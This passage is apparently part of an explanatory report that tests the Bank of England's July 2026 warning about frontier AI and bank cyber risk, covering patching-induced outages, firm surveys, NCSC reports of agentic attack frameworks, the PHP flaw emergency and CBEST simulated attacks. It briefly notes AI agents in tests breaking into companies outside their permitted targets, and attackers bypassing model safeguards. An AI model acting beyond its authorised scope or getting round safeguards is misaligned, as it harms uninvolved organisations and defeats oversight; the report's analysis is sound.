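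Staff then judge how serious the flaw is for their bank. A flaw in a firewall's control panel is urgent if anyone on the internet can reach the panel, and much less urgent if only a few administrators can. Staff cannot rely on the supplier's severity rating alone, because the supplier does not know how the bank has set up its network.

Next, the bank has to find every affected system and the services that depend on it. This takes a lot of work even when the supplier is helpful. Palo Alto Networks' *PAN-SA-2026-0015 Security Bulletin* (2026), published in November, lists at least a dozen fixed versions of the company's firewall software for a single Linux flaw, because customers run many releases. A bank with hundreds of firewalls needs to know which release each one runs. It may also unknowingly own products that contain the flawed component, since suppliers build open-source code into their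 own software.

Once staff have assigned the flaw to a team, the speed of the fix depends on who controls the code. Companies that fix their own code can move quickly. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks because, it said, they did not have to wait for volunteer maintainers. When the code belongs to a supplier, the bank has to wait. On 21 October Palo Alto Networks published *CVE-2026-109618 Impact of Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), which assessed how two critical flaws in the programming language PHP affected its products. Five days later the company had fixed only some versions of its firewall software and planned to finish by 30 October, according to Security NEXT's *「PHP2Shell」「HTTP2Shell」のいずれも影響* (2026). Banks running the other versions could limit access to the firewall's control panel but could not yet install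 a fix.

A supplier may never fix flaws in an old product it no longer supports. A bank that uses such a product then has to isolate the system, replace it or accept the risk.

The last steps are testing and installation. Testers check that the fix works and doesn't break anything else, such as a connection to another bank. Change controls then determine who must approve the change, when engineers may install it and how they will reverse it if it fails. A bank might allow changes to its payment system only on certain nights. These rules slow patching, but they exist because a mistake in a live system can be expensive. The FPC expects smaller firms to find the adjustment particularly hard. Their systems are often simpler, but they have fewer specialists and less money for the extra work.

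### How patching can cause an outage

The Bank's second claim, that more patching can cause outages even without an attacker, follows from those last steps. A fix may contain an error, conflict with other software or fail when engineers install it. If banks make more changes and the same share of them fail, they will have more failures.

Rushing may add to the problem by making each change more likely to fail. UK Finance warned that shorter deadlines could tire staff, limit testing, and cause outages. This is plausible, but neither UK Finance nor the FPC gave figures for how much the failure rate rises when firms patch faster.

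An invented example shows how reducing one of the two risks can increase the other. Suppose a bank learns of 500 new flaws each month and fixes them all, making one change for each, so its backlog does not grow. If 1% of changes cause an incident, the bank has five incidents a month. Now suppose the number of new flaws rises to 1,500 a month.

| Invented example | Fixes a month | Growth in backlog a month | Incidents a month |
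|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 500 | 0 | 5 |
| After it, with capacity for 1,000 fixes | 1,000 | 500 | 10 |
| After it, with capacity for 1,500 fixes | 1,500 | 0 | 15 |

If the bank can make 1,000 fixes a month, it has twice as many incidents as before and still falls behind. After six months it has 3,000 more unfixed flaws for an attacker to try. If it can make 1,500 fixes a month, the backlog stops growing, which reduces its exposure to attackers, but its own fixes cause three times as many incidents as before. If rushing the work also doubled the failure rate to 2%, the bank would have 30 incidents a month.

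Suppliers often put many fixes into one update, so a real bank can need fewer changes than the example assumes. If each update repaired three flaws, the bank would need only 500 changes to deal with 1,500 flaws, and would again have five incidents. But a large update is harder to test, and some suppliers now release updates more often, as Mozilla has since September.

Flaws also differ in importance. If 600 of the 1,500 are serious, a bank that can fix 1,000 can fix all the serious ones and let minor flaws wait. This works only if the bank can tell which flaws are serious, and reviewers overruled more than a third of the high and critical ratings from Anthropic's model. A lasting backlog is also much worse than a temporary one. If new flaws fell back to 500 a month after half a year, the bank would clear its 3,000 extra flaws in another six months.

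In other ways, the example understates the possible harm. It gives every incident equal weight, although one might delay a report by ten minutes and another might stop payments for a day. It also covers only one bank, but if a supplier sends a faulty fix to all its customers, several banks could lose the same service at once.

### Whether automation could lower the failure rate

AI can help fix flaws as well as find them, which is the obvious reply to the Bank. In the invented example, a bank making 1,500 changes a month would return to five incidents a month if its failure rate fell from 1% to about 0.33%. With 1,000 changes, a rate of 0.5% would be enough. Better testing has greatly improved software before, so neither rate is absurd.

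OpenAI's model found 81 flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes. Mozilla planned to have AI scan each code change as engineers submit it, which could catch a faulty fix before it reaches users. Mozilla has also reduced the number of fixes it needs by removing whole classes of flaw. After several researchers escaped one of Firefox's protective barriers by the same route, Mozilla changed the browser's design to close that route. When it later reviewed the AI's logs, it found that the model had tried the route many times and failed.

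Banks can also give engineers more time to test a fix by using "virtual patching", which Palo Alto Networks promotes. Security software blocks attempts to use the flaw while the flawed program stays unchanged. But adding a blocking rule also changes a live system, and a badly written rule could block legitimate payments.

Even with automation, more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla was well placed to automate because it controls its own code, already had extensive automated tests, and had built its system for handling AI findings before it received Mythos Preview. A bank with decades-old software and many suppliers has few of these advantages. It cannot use AI to rewrite a supplier's closed product, and it may have no automated test that shows whether a change to an old system is safe.

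The FPC therefore had good reason to expect more patching, but less reason to write that errors would increase "in any scenario". Errors will increase only if the number of changes grows faster than the failure rate falls. That is the more likely outcome for banks with old systems, at least for the next few years, but a bank with modern systems and thorough automated tests might avoid it. The FPC didn't say what share of banks' changes fail now, so outsiders cannot tell how much the failure rate would have to fall to prevent an increase in errors.

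## What financial firms report, and the record of attacks and outages

Surveys show that financial firms were already very worried about cyberattacks before the strongest AI models appeared. Attacks by people using AI agents have clearly increased since the Bank's July warning, but the best-documented cases are not attacks on banks.

### The Bank's survey of early 2026

Twice a year the Bank of England asks firms what could do most damage to the UK financial system. According to its *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026), 57 firms replied between 19 January and 16 February 2026, a response rate of 66%. Most respondents are executives in charge of risk management or of their firm's cash and funding. They work at banks, building societies, insurers, asset managers, hedge funds, pension funds, clearing houses and some large companies outside finance. The Bank gives every reply the same weight,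 whether it comes from a hedge fund or a high-street bank.

Respondents list, in their own words, the five risks that would have the greatest impact if they happened, and the Bank sorts the answers into 26 categories. In this round, 82% of respondents listed a cyberattack, second only to geopolitical risk at 95%. Cyberattack came first for 26%, up six percentage points from the previous survey. When asked which of the five risks would be hardest for their firm to manage, 77% ranked cyberattack in their top three, the highest share the Bank has recorded, while 56% ranked it among the three most likely to happen.

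| Survey | Listed cyberattack (%) | Listed risks from AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, second half | 74 | 0 |
| 2023, first half | 75 | 0 |
| 2023, second half | 80 | 7 |
| 2024, first half | 70 | 14 |
| 2024, second half | 80 | 15 |
| 2025, first half | 73 | 16 |
| 2025, second half | 85 | 20 |
| 2026, first half | 82 | 32 |

Concern about cyberattacks has been high throughout this period, but it has risen and fallen without a steady trend. With 57 respondents, one firm changes the result by almost two percentage points, so small changes mean little. The six-point rise in the share of firms that put cyberattack first amounts to three or four firms.

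The AI concerns that stood out in the replies were the high share prices of AI companies and the loss of jobs to AI, so the rise in the right-hand column is not clear evidence of growing fear of AI-powered hacking. The Bank also put each answer into only one category. A reply such as "cyberattacks using AI" would have counted either as a cyberattack or as an AI risk, so the survey cannot show how many firms were worried about AI and cyberattacks in combination.

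The survey closed seven weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so it does not capture firms' reactions to that model. Firms in the survey already ranked the danger the FPC warned about near the top of their list of risks. Even so, 93% were fairly or very confident that the UK financial system would remain stable over the next three years.

### Surveys about AI

A later survey, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), asked about AI directly. It was published on 26 October and is the fourth in a series. The two regulators received answers from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). When firms rated the risk of AI-related cyber threats being exploited at scale, 57% called it high or severe now, and 80% expected it to be high or severe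 over the next one to three years. Firms also said that the most significant danger to the financial system from widespread use of AI is that it could amplify cyber risk.

These answers are closer to the FPC's subject than the Systemic Risk Survey is, but "AI-related cyber threats" could cover both a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank and one who tricks the bank's own AI system into revealing data. The second danger is growing as firms adopt AI. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, although only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as initiating payments.

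The survey also has some evidence on how one failure could affect many firms. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the reported relationships with such providers. The regulators cautioned against close comparisons with earlier years because the survey's respondents and scope had changed.

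Other surveys found similar concerns but add little evidence. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) reports that 48% of respondents in a global study by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance named "adversarial AI" as a top concern. MoneyAge's *Financial firms urged to balance AI benefits against growing risks* describes a smaller British survey of 78 senior finance professionals and observers, some of whom do not work at financial firms. Cyber threats were among their three biggest concerns.

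Surveys like these are good evidence of what managers worry about, and so of where they are likely to spend money. The answers may also draw on break-ins and near misses that firms have never made public. But the surveys don't measure how often attacks happen or whether a firm could withstand one. A firm might rate the threat as severe because it has seen more attacks, or because its managers have read about attacks in the news.

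The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the Bank cites the concerns of firms that read its warnings. In a May speech published by the Bank, for example, FPC member Oakes used the Systemic Risk Survey to show how seriously the industry takes cyberattacks. Agreement between the Bank and the firms is therefore weaker support for the July warning than it would be if each had reached its view independently.

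Firms have also reported benefits. On 2 September the FCA published what firms had told it about frontier AI and cyber resilience. In one observation summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2026), firms saw the discovery and analysis of cyber weaknesses improve as the models advanced. This first-hand experience is more informative than a rating of a future threat, but it concerns the firms' own use of AI and is not evidence of what attackers had gained.

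### The record before the warning

The NCSC counts the incidents it helps with across the whole British economy. In the year to August 2025 it received 1,727 reports, of which 429 needed its support, and it classed 204 of those as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents*. It put 18 of the incidents in its second-highest category, "highly significant", almost 50% more than a year earlier, according to National Technology News' *‘Highly significant’ cyber-attacks rise by almost 50%, warns NCSC*.

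The number of incidents the NCSC considered nationally significant rose from 89 to 204, but Out-Law News' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* notes that calls for the NCSC's support stayed level. The rise therefore does not mean that attacks on British organisations more than doubled. If the NCSC also handled about the same number of incidents in both years, the share it considered nationally significant went from roughly a fifth to nearly a half. So attacks became more serious, or the NCSC became readier to call them serious, or both.

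The best-known victims of cyberattacks in 2025 were outside finance, and included the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and the retailers Marks and Spencer and Co-op. The law firm Slaughter and May cites an estimate that a ransomware attack, in which criminals typically lock a company's data and demand payment, cost Marks and Spencer more than £300 million. All three attacks came before the models that prompted the Bank's warning. They show that criminals could already do severe damage to a large, well-resourced company, so a similar attack in 2026 would not by itself be evidence that AI had made attackers more capable.

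States are also behind many attacks. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in June 2026 that it had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the 12 months to May. He said about 75% could be linked to hostile states. Computer Weekly's headline, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026), conflicts with this account. It attributes all 200 to states and gives a shorter period, which would mean 40 incidents a month rather than about 17.

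None of these totals includes a separate figure for banks, and the count of 204 incidents ended ten months before the FPC issued its warning. The totals are a baseline for later counts, but they cannot be used to test the claim that frontier AI has made things worse.

### AI agents in real attacks

The most direct test so far comes from the NCSC, which said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that let an AI model operate hacking tools itself, try one weakness after another and adjust to the results. Developers originally designed them for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked as a test.

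The statement came from *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, an NCSC blog post by David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, with an incident handler and a data scientist. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the framework that was attracting the most attention, to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

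AI use is well established in these cases because NCSC staff worked on the incidents and the frameworks are "noisy", meaning that their rapid, exhaustive searches are easy to detect. The known cases are probably not typical, because an attacker who used AI more quietly, for instance to write one convincing email or adapt one piece of malicious code, would leave much less evidence. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

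The NCSC described "an uplift in capability", but it also said that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. These statements are compatible because the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, so attackers can check many more systems for known weaknesses.

This supports the part of the July warning about more numerous and faster attacks. The NCSC said a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. The Bank also wrote that AI would increase the "sophistication" of attacks, but there is little sign of that here. Up to November, AI had mostly made ordinary attacks quicker and cheaper.

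The attackers did not need the best models either. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to free hacking frameworks combined with cheap, capable open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. In July, Bailey offered reassurances about the cost of frontier models and the limits on access to them, but these barriers offer little protection if a cheaper model can find an unpatched server.

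Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months as it launched its annual review. Officials pointed to the surge in flaws that suppliers were finding and fixing, including more than a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. This seems to contradict the blog post, probably because the two describe different flaws. Defenders were using AI to find new flaws at a record rate, while attackers were using it mainly on old ones that organisations had never fixed.

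If so, the wave of attacks that the July report's flaw counts seemed to point to had not arrived by early November. It still could, because every published fix reveals where the flaw was, and attackers can then look for organisations that have not installed the fix.

NCSC officials have also addressed whether attackers or defenders gain more, a question the FPC left open. Chismon thought attackers would benefit more in the short term, because automated defences were not mature enough to rely on. In the annual review, the NCSC said that defenders, who own their systems and can monitor and change them, would keep the "structural advantage" only if they invested in using it.

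### Reports from Japan and the United States

The figures from Japan are more striking, but AI's role is less certain. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven.

Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but this has not been established for each case. The timing fits the rise that the NCSC saw in Britain from September. But a few large break-ins can produce a sudden jump in reports, because when attackers break into a company that stores data for hundreds of clients, each client may have to file its own report. The total also covers the whole economy, so it does not show whether banks fared better or worse than other sectors.

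On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). This is stronger evidence of AI use than the general suspicion in Japan, because an investigating agency is asserting it. The warning covers banks, since the US government counts financial services as a critical infrastructure sector. It is not evidence that a bank's defences failed, because a campaign can target a sector without getting into any company in it.

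### Whether attackers have used AI to break into banks

None of the incidents described so far is a confirmed case of someone using AI to break into a bank, in Britain or elsewhere. The European Commission is the clearest named victim. Martin's account of the NCSC's statement mentions "multiple sectors" but does not name finance.

This is weak evidence that banks have escaped such attacks. The incidents are a small selection, and the agencies that investigate attacks rarely name the victims. A bank has reason to keep quiet about a break-in that customers did not notice, because the news could cause the loss of confidence that the FPC fears. It would tell its regulators, but they treat such reports as confidential. An attack that stopped payments for a day would be much harder to hide, so the public record is a better guide to disruptive attacks than to those customers don't notice.

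Banks may also have been less exposed to this wave. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and regulators supervise banks' security more closely than most companies'. That explanation depends on how well banks follow good practice, and simulated attacks test this better than press reports.

### The PHP emergency

Events in October illustrated the FPC's second claim, that AI could cause disruption even without a successful attack. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in it. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

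Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

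In this case, defenders are known to have used AI to find the flaws. Attackers' use of AI was a reasonable fear but was not established. The operators of the BBC's and Wikimedia's sites caused the disruption to readers by restricting access, which they judged safer than staying fully open.

Neither organisation is a bank, but the flaws affected more than websites, as the delayed fixes for Palo Alto Networks' firewalls showed. A bank with such a flaw in its payment service would have faced the same choice as the BBC. Limiting access to a news site for an evening annoys readers, but suspending payments could cause a bank to miss the deadline for wages and house purchases. The bank's impact tolerance applies whether an attacker or the bank itself has stopped the service.

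The episode is also some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the July report. Two critical flaws in software used by most of the web became known before many organisations could fix them, which is close to the situation the FPC feared, but five days later there was still no sign of mass attacks. Emergency measures may have prevented them, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit on real sites than on a decoy.

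### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). In the same week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft also said AI had not caused its outage.

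Large systems fail often, and a few failures will sometimes happen in the same week by chance, so such a cluster does not by itself mean they had a common cause. To show that outages had become more common, someone would have to compare the number over several months with the number in earlier years, counting small outages as well as those that made the news.

AI did have one indirect role, in the NSA's outage. The US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to the patching of flaws, at a time when organisations were hurrying to fix those that AI had found. This is the closest real example of the patching failures that the FPC described. The account rests on the director's statement, and no published investigation shows which change failed or whether haste was to blame. But the NSA has some of the most skilled computer security staff in the world, so evidently even organisations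 with ample expertise can have this problem.

JPMorgan Chase is the only bank among the organisations that the Associated Press listed, and its outage is a poor test of the July warning. The absence of evidence for a cyberattack counts against the first of the FPC's two explanations, but the cause could have been a hurried patch, an ordinary software error or failed equipment. Banks had outages of all these kinds long before frontier AI, so a rise in their number would not show how much AI had contributed unless the cause of each outage was known.

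## Simulated attacks on individual banks

The most direct public evidence on banks' defences comes from CBEST, a programme in which professional testers attack a financial firm's live systems without most of its staff knowing. UK regulators have used it since 2014. In 13 tests in 2025, the testers exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, unpatched systems and badly tuned alarms. Those tests took place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so they show firms' defences shortly before the models that led to the Bank's warning appeared.

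### How a CBEST test works

A firm takes a CBEST test when the PRA and FCA ask it to as part of regular supervision, when the firm requests one, or after an incident. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the firm appoints a small "control group" of senior people to manage the test, and nobody else on its staff may know about it. A security team that expected an attack would watch more closely than usual, which would make the firm's defences look better than they are.

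According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the regulators first choose the important business services to test, such as making payments. The control group proposes the systems that support each service, and the two sides agree on the testers' goals: reading confidential data, altering it, or making the service unavailable. The firm also hires outside specialists from companies that the Bank has accredited. These steps take about six weeks.

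Threat intelligence specialists then spend about ten weeks studying the firm as an attacker would. They find out what an outsider could learn about it and which criminals or states might attack it. Real attackers may have months to prepare, so the firm gives the specialists information about its structure and systems to partly make up for their shorter time. The specialists turn their research into attack scenarios, which the regulators review.

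The penetration testers have about 14 weeks to plan, carry out and review the attack. They work on the firm's live systems, unless legal or ethical reasons prevent it, and usually report their progress every week. The control group can halt the test at any time if a service is in danger. If the testers get stuck, the control group can help them past the obstacle so that they have time to try the defences behind it. The testers are allowed to reach a position from which they could do serious damage, but must stop before doing any.

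After the attack, the testers interview the firm's security staff, assess how well they detected and responded to it, and give an opinion on what the testers could have achieved with more time. The test has no pass mark. The firm then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, which takes about four weeks to agree. Supervisors follow the plan's progress for six to 12 months or longer. From launch to an agreed plan, a test takes nine to 12 months on average.

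The firm chooses and pays the testers, so they have a reason to please it. The Bank therefore tells testers to report any firm that tries to leave vulnerable systems out of the test, warn its security team or soften the findings.

### STAR-FS and CQUEST

STAR-FS, which the regulators introduced in 2024, is a similar test for firms whose failure would be less dangerous to the financial system. Accredited testers still attack live systems, but the firm manages the test itself and sends the regulators a summary and a plan to fix the weaknesses found. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide* (2024) makes the assessment of detection and response optional, and lets a firm add caveats to findings it disagrees with before the regulators see them. More firms can afford such a test, but it gives the regulators less independent evidence.

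CQUEST is a questionnaire rather than a simulated attack. It has 50 multiple-choice questions on six subjects, from governance to recovery, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*. Supervisors can ask for evidence to support the answers. Even so, a firm could answer honestly that it monitors its network without knowing that the monitoring would miss an intruder. A simulated attack might reveal that weakness.

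### The findings of 2023 and 2025

Before 2023, the regulators shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish a summary each year. The Bank of England (2025) based its latest findings on 13 tests at banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructures (firms such as clearing houses), but did not say how many were at banks. It did not give the number of tests for 2023.

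Many of the same weaknesses appear in both years:

| | Common gaps in 2023 | Weaknesses testers exploited in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weak rules on access; no second login check on some critical systems | Weak passwords; accounts with more access than they needed |
| Stored passwords | Passwords in places that many staff could reach | Passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders |
| Networks | Too little separation between parts of the corporate network | Too little separation around critical systems, and between development and live systems |
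| Detection | Too few records of activity; too few specialist staff | Poorly tuned alarms; ineffective network monitoring |
| Data | Inadequate or inconsistent protection | Weak encryption of stored data |
| Staff | Sensitive details in job adverts and on social media | The same, plus staff who fell for deceptive messages and helpdesks that barely checked callers' identities |
| Patching | Not listed | Unpatched systems |

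The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* fits the same pattern and also reports that some firms noticed the testers but could not contain them.

Firms seem to have improved at threat intelligence, which means collecting and using information about attackers. They scored relatively poorly on it in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it was the strongest area for most of them. Firms score themselves first, though an outside specialist then reviews the scores.

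The repetition does not prove that firms ignored earlier findings. The regulators do not publish which firms they test, so the firms with weak passwords in 2025 may differ from those in 2023. The summaries also do not show whether a weakness became more or less common. The 2023 summary listed examples of good defences, such as security staff who removed the testers before they could affect an important service. The 2025 summary reads more harshly because it has no comparable list, but leaving one out may have been an editorial choice.

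The testers recorded 469 successful tactics in 2025, an average of 36 per test. This total may be less serious than it sounds. The Bank did not say how many attempts failed, how often the control group helped the testers, or how many tests ended with control of an important service. Some of the 469 may have been minor steps, since the Bank's list of attack stages starts with gathering public information about employees.

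### What weak basics mean when attackers have AI

In their joint statement of May 2026, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury warned that firms that had underinvested in basic defences would become more exposed. The CBEST findings make this warning more worrying because they show gaps in these defences at some of the firms that regulators supervise most closely.

AI agents were also exploiting gaps of this kind in the attacks the NCSC described in November. Those agents are easy to detect if a bank's alarms work, but the 2025 findings included poorly tuned alarms.

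There is some evidence that basic security measures help. In 2023 the regulators reported, without publishing figures, that firms with securely configured systems disrupted the simpler attacks by less skilled simulated attackers, and that firms with mature defences were more likely to disrupt even the most sophisticated ones. Measures such as separating networks and limiting each account's access should obstruct an AI agent as well as a person.

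The warning about underinvestment has less support. CBEST shows that the gaps exist, but the published findings do not include what each firm spent. A bank can spend heavily on security and still have unpatched systems, for example because it has taken over another bank's old technology. More spending on finding flaws may not help either. After reviewing several firms, the FCA warned that it could create bottlenecks, according to Linklaters' *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*.

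### How far the results can be trusted

The regulators pool the results and remove firms' names because a list of one bank's weaknesses would help criminals. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 13 firms had weak passwords, or whether a payment service was ever at risk. Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment* quotes Bailey as saying that regulators require banks to "prove" their resilience through stress tests and penetration testing. Supervisors see each firm's results and can press it to make repairs, but the public sees no proof for any particular bank. The test also has no pass mark, so it is better at revealing weaknesses than at proving resilience.

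The firms in CBEST are mostly large and important to the financial system, so the results may not hold for smaller banks. STAR-FS could help show whether they do, but the 2025 findings are based only on CBEST.

A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and argued that firms should use them to supplement their own regular testing. AI makes this limitation more serious. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every four to six months, as recent estimates suggest, it grows roughly three- to eightfold during a test that takes nine to 12 months. The specialists' initial assumptions about attackers could therefore be out of date before the firm finishes its repairs.

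AI-driven attackers differ from human testers mainly in speed and number. CBEST already simulates highly capable states and criminal groups, so an AI model with the skill of a good human hacker would not be a new kind of opponent. But suppose a bank's staff need six hours to notice an intruder and cut off access. They would stop human testers who take three days to reach the payment system, but not an equally skilled AI agent that takes two hours. Several agents attacking at once could also produce more alarms than the staff can investigate.

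In other respects, CBEST may be harder for a bank to withstand than a real attack. Testers get inside information, and sometimes help getting past an obstacle, that a criminal would not have. The tests are therefore good at finding weaknesses deep inside a network but a poor guide to how often an outsider would reach them.

Finally, testers stop before they cause damage, so CBEST shows little about how quickly a bank could restore a service that an attacker had destroyed. The Bank's system-wide tests cover recovery more directly.

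### Updating CBEST for attackers with AI

The Bank has said it is adding AI scenarios to its tests, but not how CBEST will change. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told the Treasury Committee on 1 April that the Bank was working AI scenarios into "various forms of cyber and operational testing" (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Her letter came six days before the Mythos announcement, so the work was under way by then. She added that CMORG had already published two scenarios of attackers using new AI technology, which firms can use in their own tests.

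In July the Bank of England repeated the plan and listed CBEST and STAR-FS among its existing tools, without saying that either would change. The only tests Bailey named in his letter to Hillier were the system-wide ones. A week later, however, UK Finance wrote that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for both CBEST and STAR-FS. UK Finance works closely with the Bank and may have known this from their discussions, or it may have read more into the July report than the Bank wrote. The most specific commitment since then also concerns a system-wide test. The Bank will include frontier AI in its 2027 exercise, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

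CBEST could include AI-equipped attackers without new rules, because its scenarios are based on threat intelligence for each firm. The 2025 findings already list "AI-driven automation" among the methods of highly capable attackers. But in its guide, the Bank tells the specialists to focus on probable attacks rather than all theoretically possible ones, and to support their scenarios with evidence of real attacks. This keeps the tests realistic, but they may include a new kind of attacker only after it has attacked someone. Since the NCSC's statement in November, specialists have had much better evidence for a scenario in which criminals use AI agents.

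Using an AI agent to carry out the simulated attack would be harder than writing one into a scenario. Testers need legal permission for every system they attack, and agents in other organisations' tests have already broken into companies that were not meant to be targets. On a bank's live systems, an agent could also interrupt real payments before the control group could stop it. Testers could reduce the danger by having a person approve each step, but the test would then not reproduce the speed of an AI-driven attack.

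## The Bank's three scenarios for financial stability

A CBEST test examines one firm, but the FPC has to judge the danger to the whole financial system. In July it knew that AI models were improving fast, but it did not know how soon criminals would have the best ones or how well banks would respond, so it described three scenarios. In the mildest, defenders stay ahead of attackers. In another, large banks cope, but disruption reaches them through shared suppliers. In the worst, unfixed software flaws pile up and a system-wide cyber event becomes more likely.

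The Bank of England says the outcome depends on how much more capable the models become, how quickly attackers get access to them, and how quickly firms adapt.

### Why better models might favour attackers

Better models help both banks and attackers. The FPC thought they might help attackers more, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the bank has overlooked.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a bank has 500 flaws to fix in a month and overlooks one in 1,000 on average. The chance that it overlooks at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If the number triples to 1,500 and the staff are equally careful, the chance rises to about 78%. To bring it back to 39%, they would have to overlook only one in 3,000.

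One overlooked flaw rarely gives an attacker control of a payment system, because banks use several layers of defence. If an attacker has to get past three separate barriers, and each has a 39% chance of containing a usable gap, all three will have one about 6% of the time. If the chance for each barrier doubles to 78%, all three will have one about 47% of the time. Layers therefore protect well against occasional mistakes but much less well against a general rise in the number of gaps.

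The asymmetry can also favour the bank. Once inside a network, an attacker has to avoid every alarm, while the bank needs to notice and act on only one. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 20% chance of discovery, the attacker finishes unnoticed only about 11% of the time. The FPC did not include this in its argument. The bank has this advantage only if the alarms work and someone responds in time, and CBEST testers had found poorly tuned alarms at some firms.

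The FPC expected the models' remaining weaknesses to shrink. It reasoned that reliable, covert attacks on defended targets depend on abilities similar to those that had just improved, such as using tools and recovering from errors. It also cited evidence that AI was speeding up parts of AI research, though nobody had shown that AI could improve itself without people. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra in September was consistent with the FPC's expectation.

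### The defenders' head start

The main counterargument is that defenders had the best models first. In July the leading models were "closed-weight", so their developers kept the parameters secret and could choose their customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The FPC accepted that, for now, defenders might find frontier AI easier to use than attackers did.

A head start helps defenders only if they fix flaws before it ends. By early November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The companies with early access did better on their own products, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox showed, and banks that use those products benefit from the fixes.

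British banks could not rely on having early access, because it depended partly on US government decisions. At the July press conference, a Reuters journalist asked whether UK banks had Mythos. Bailey replied that access tended to "differ week by week" and welcomed the model's return (Bank of England, 2026). According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

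### How capable models reach attackers

The FPC judged that the barriers to access would probably delay misuse rather than prevent it. Attackers could bypass a model's safeguards, take over a legitimate customer's account, or exploit a provider that checks its customers poorly. An insider could leak a model, or a thief could steal its parameters.

Safeguards became more important when companies began selling such models to the public. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A month later, Bailey told the Treasury Committee that access to such models, "at least in their most powerful forms", was restricted to trusted partners. The qualification made his statement accurate, but by then Anthropic was relying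 on automatic safeguards as well as on its choice of customers.

Such safeguards are hard to get right because attackers and defenders often make the same requests. A bank's engineer and a thief might both ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of code, and a safeguard strict enough to stop the thief would also hinder the engineer. The FPC said that existing safeguards were not fully reliable.

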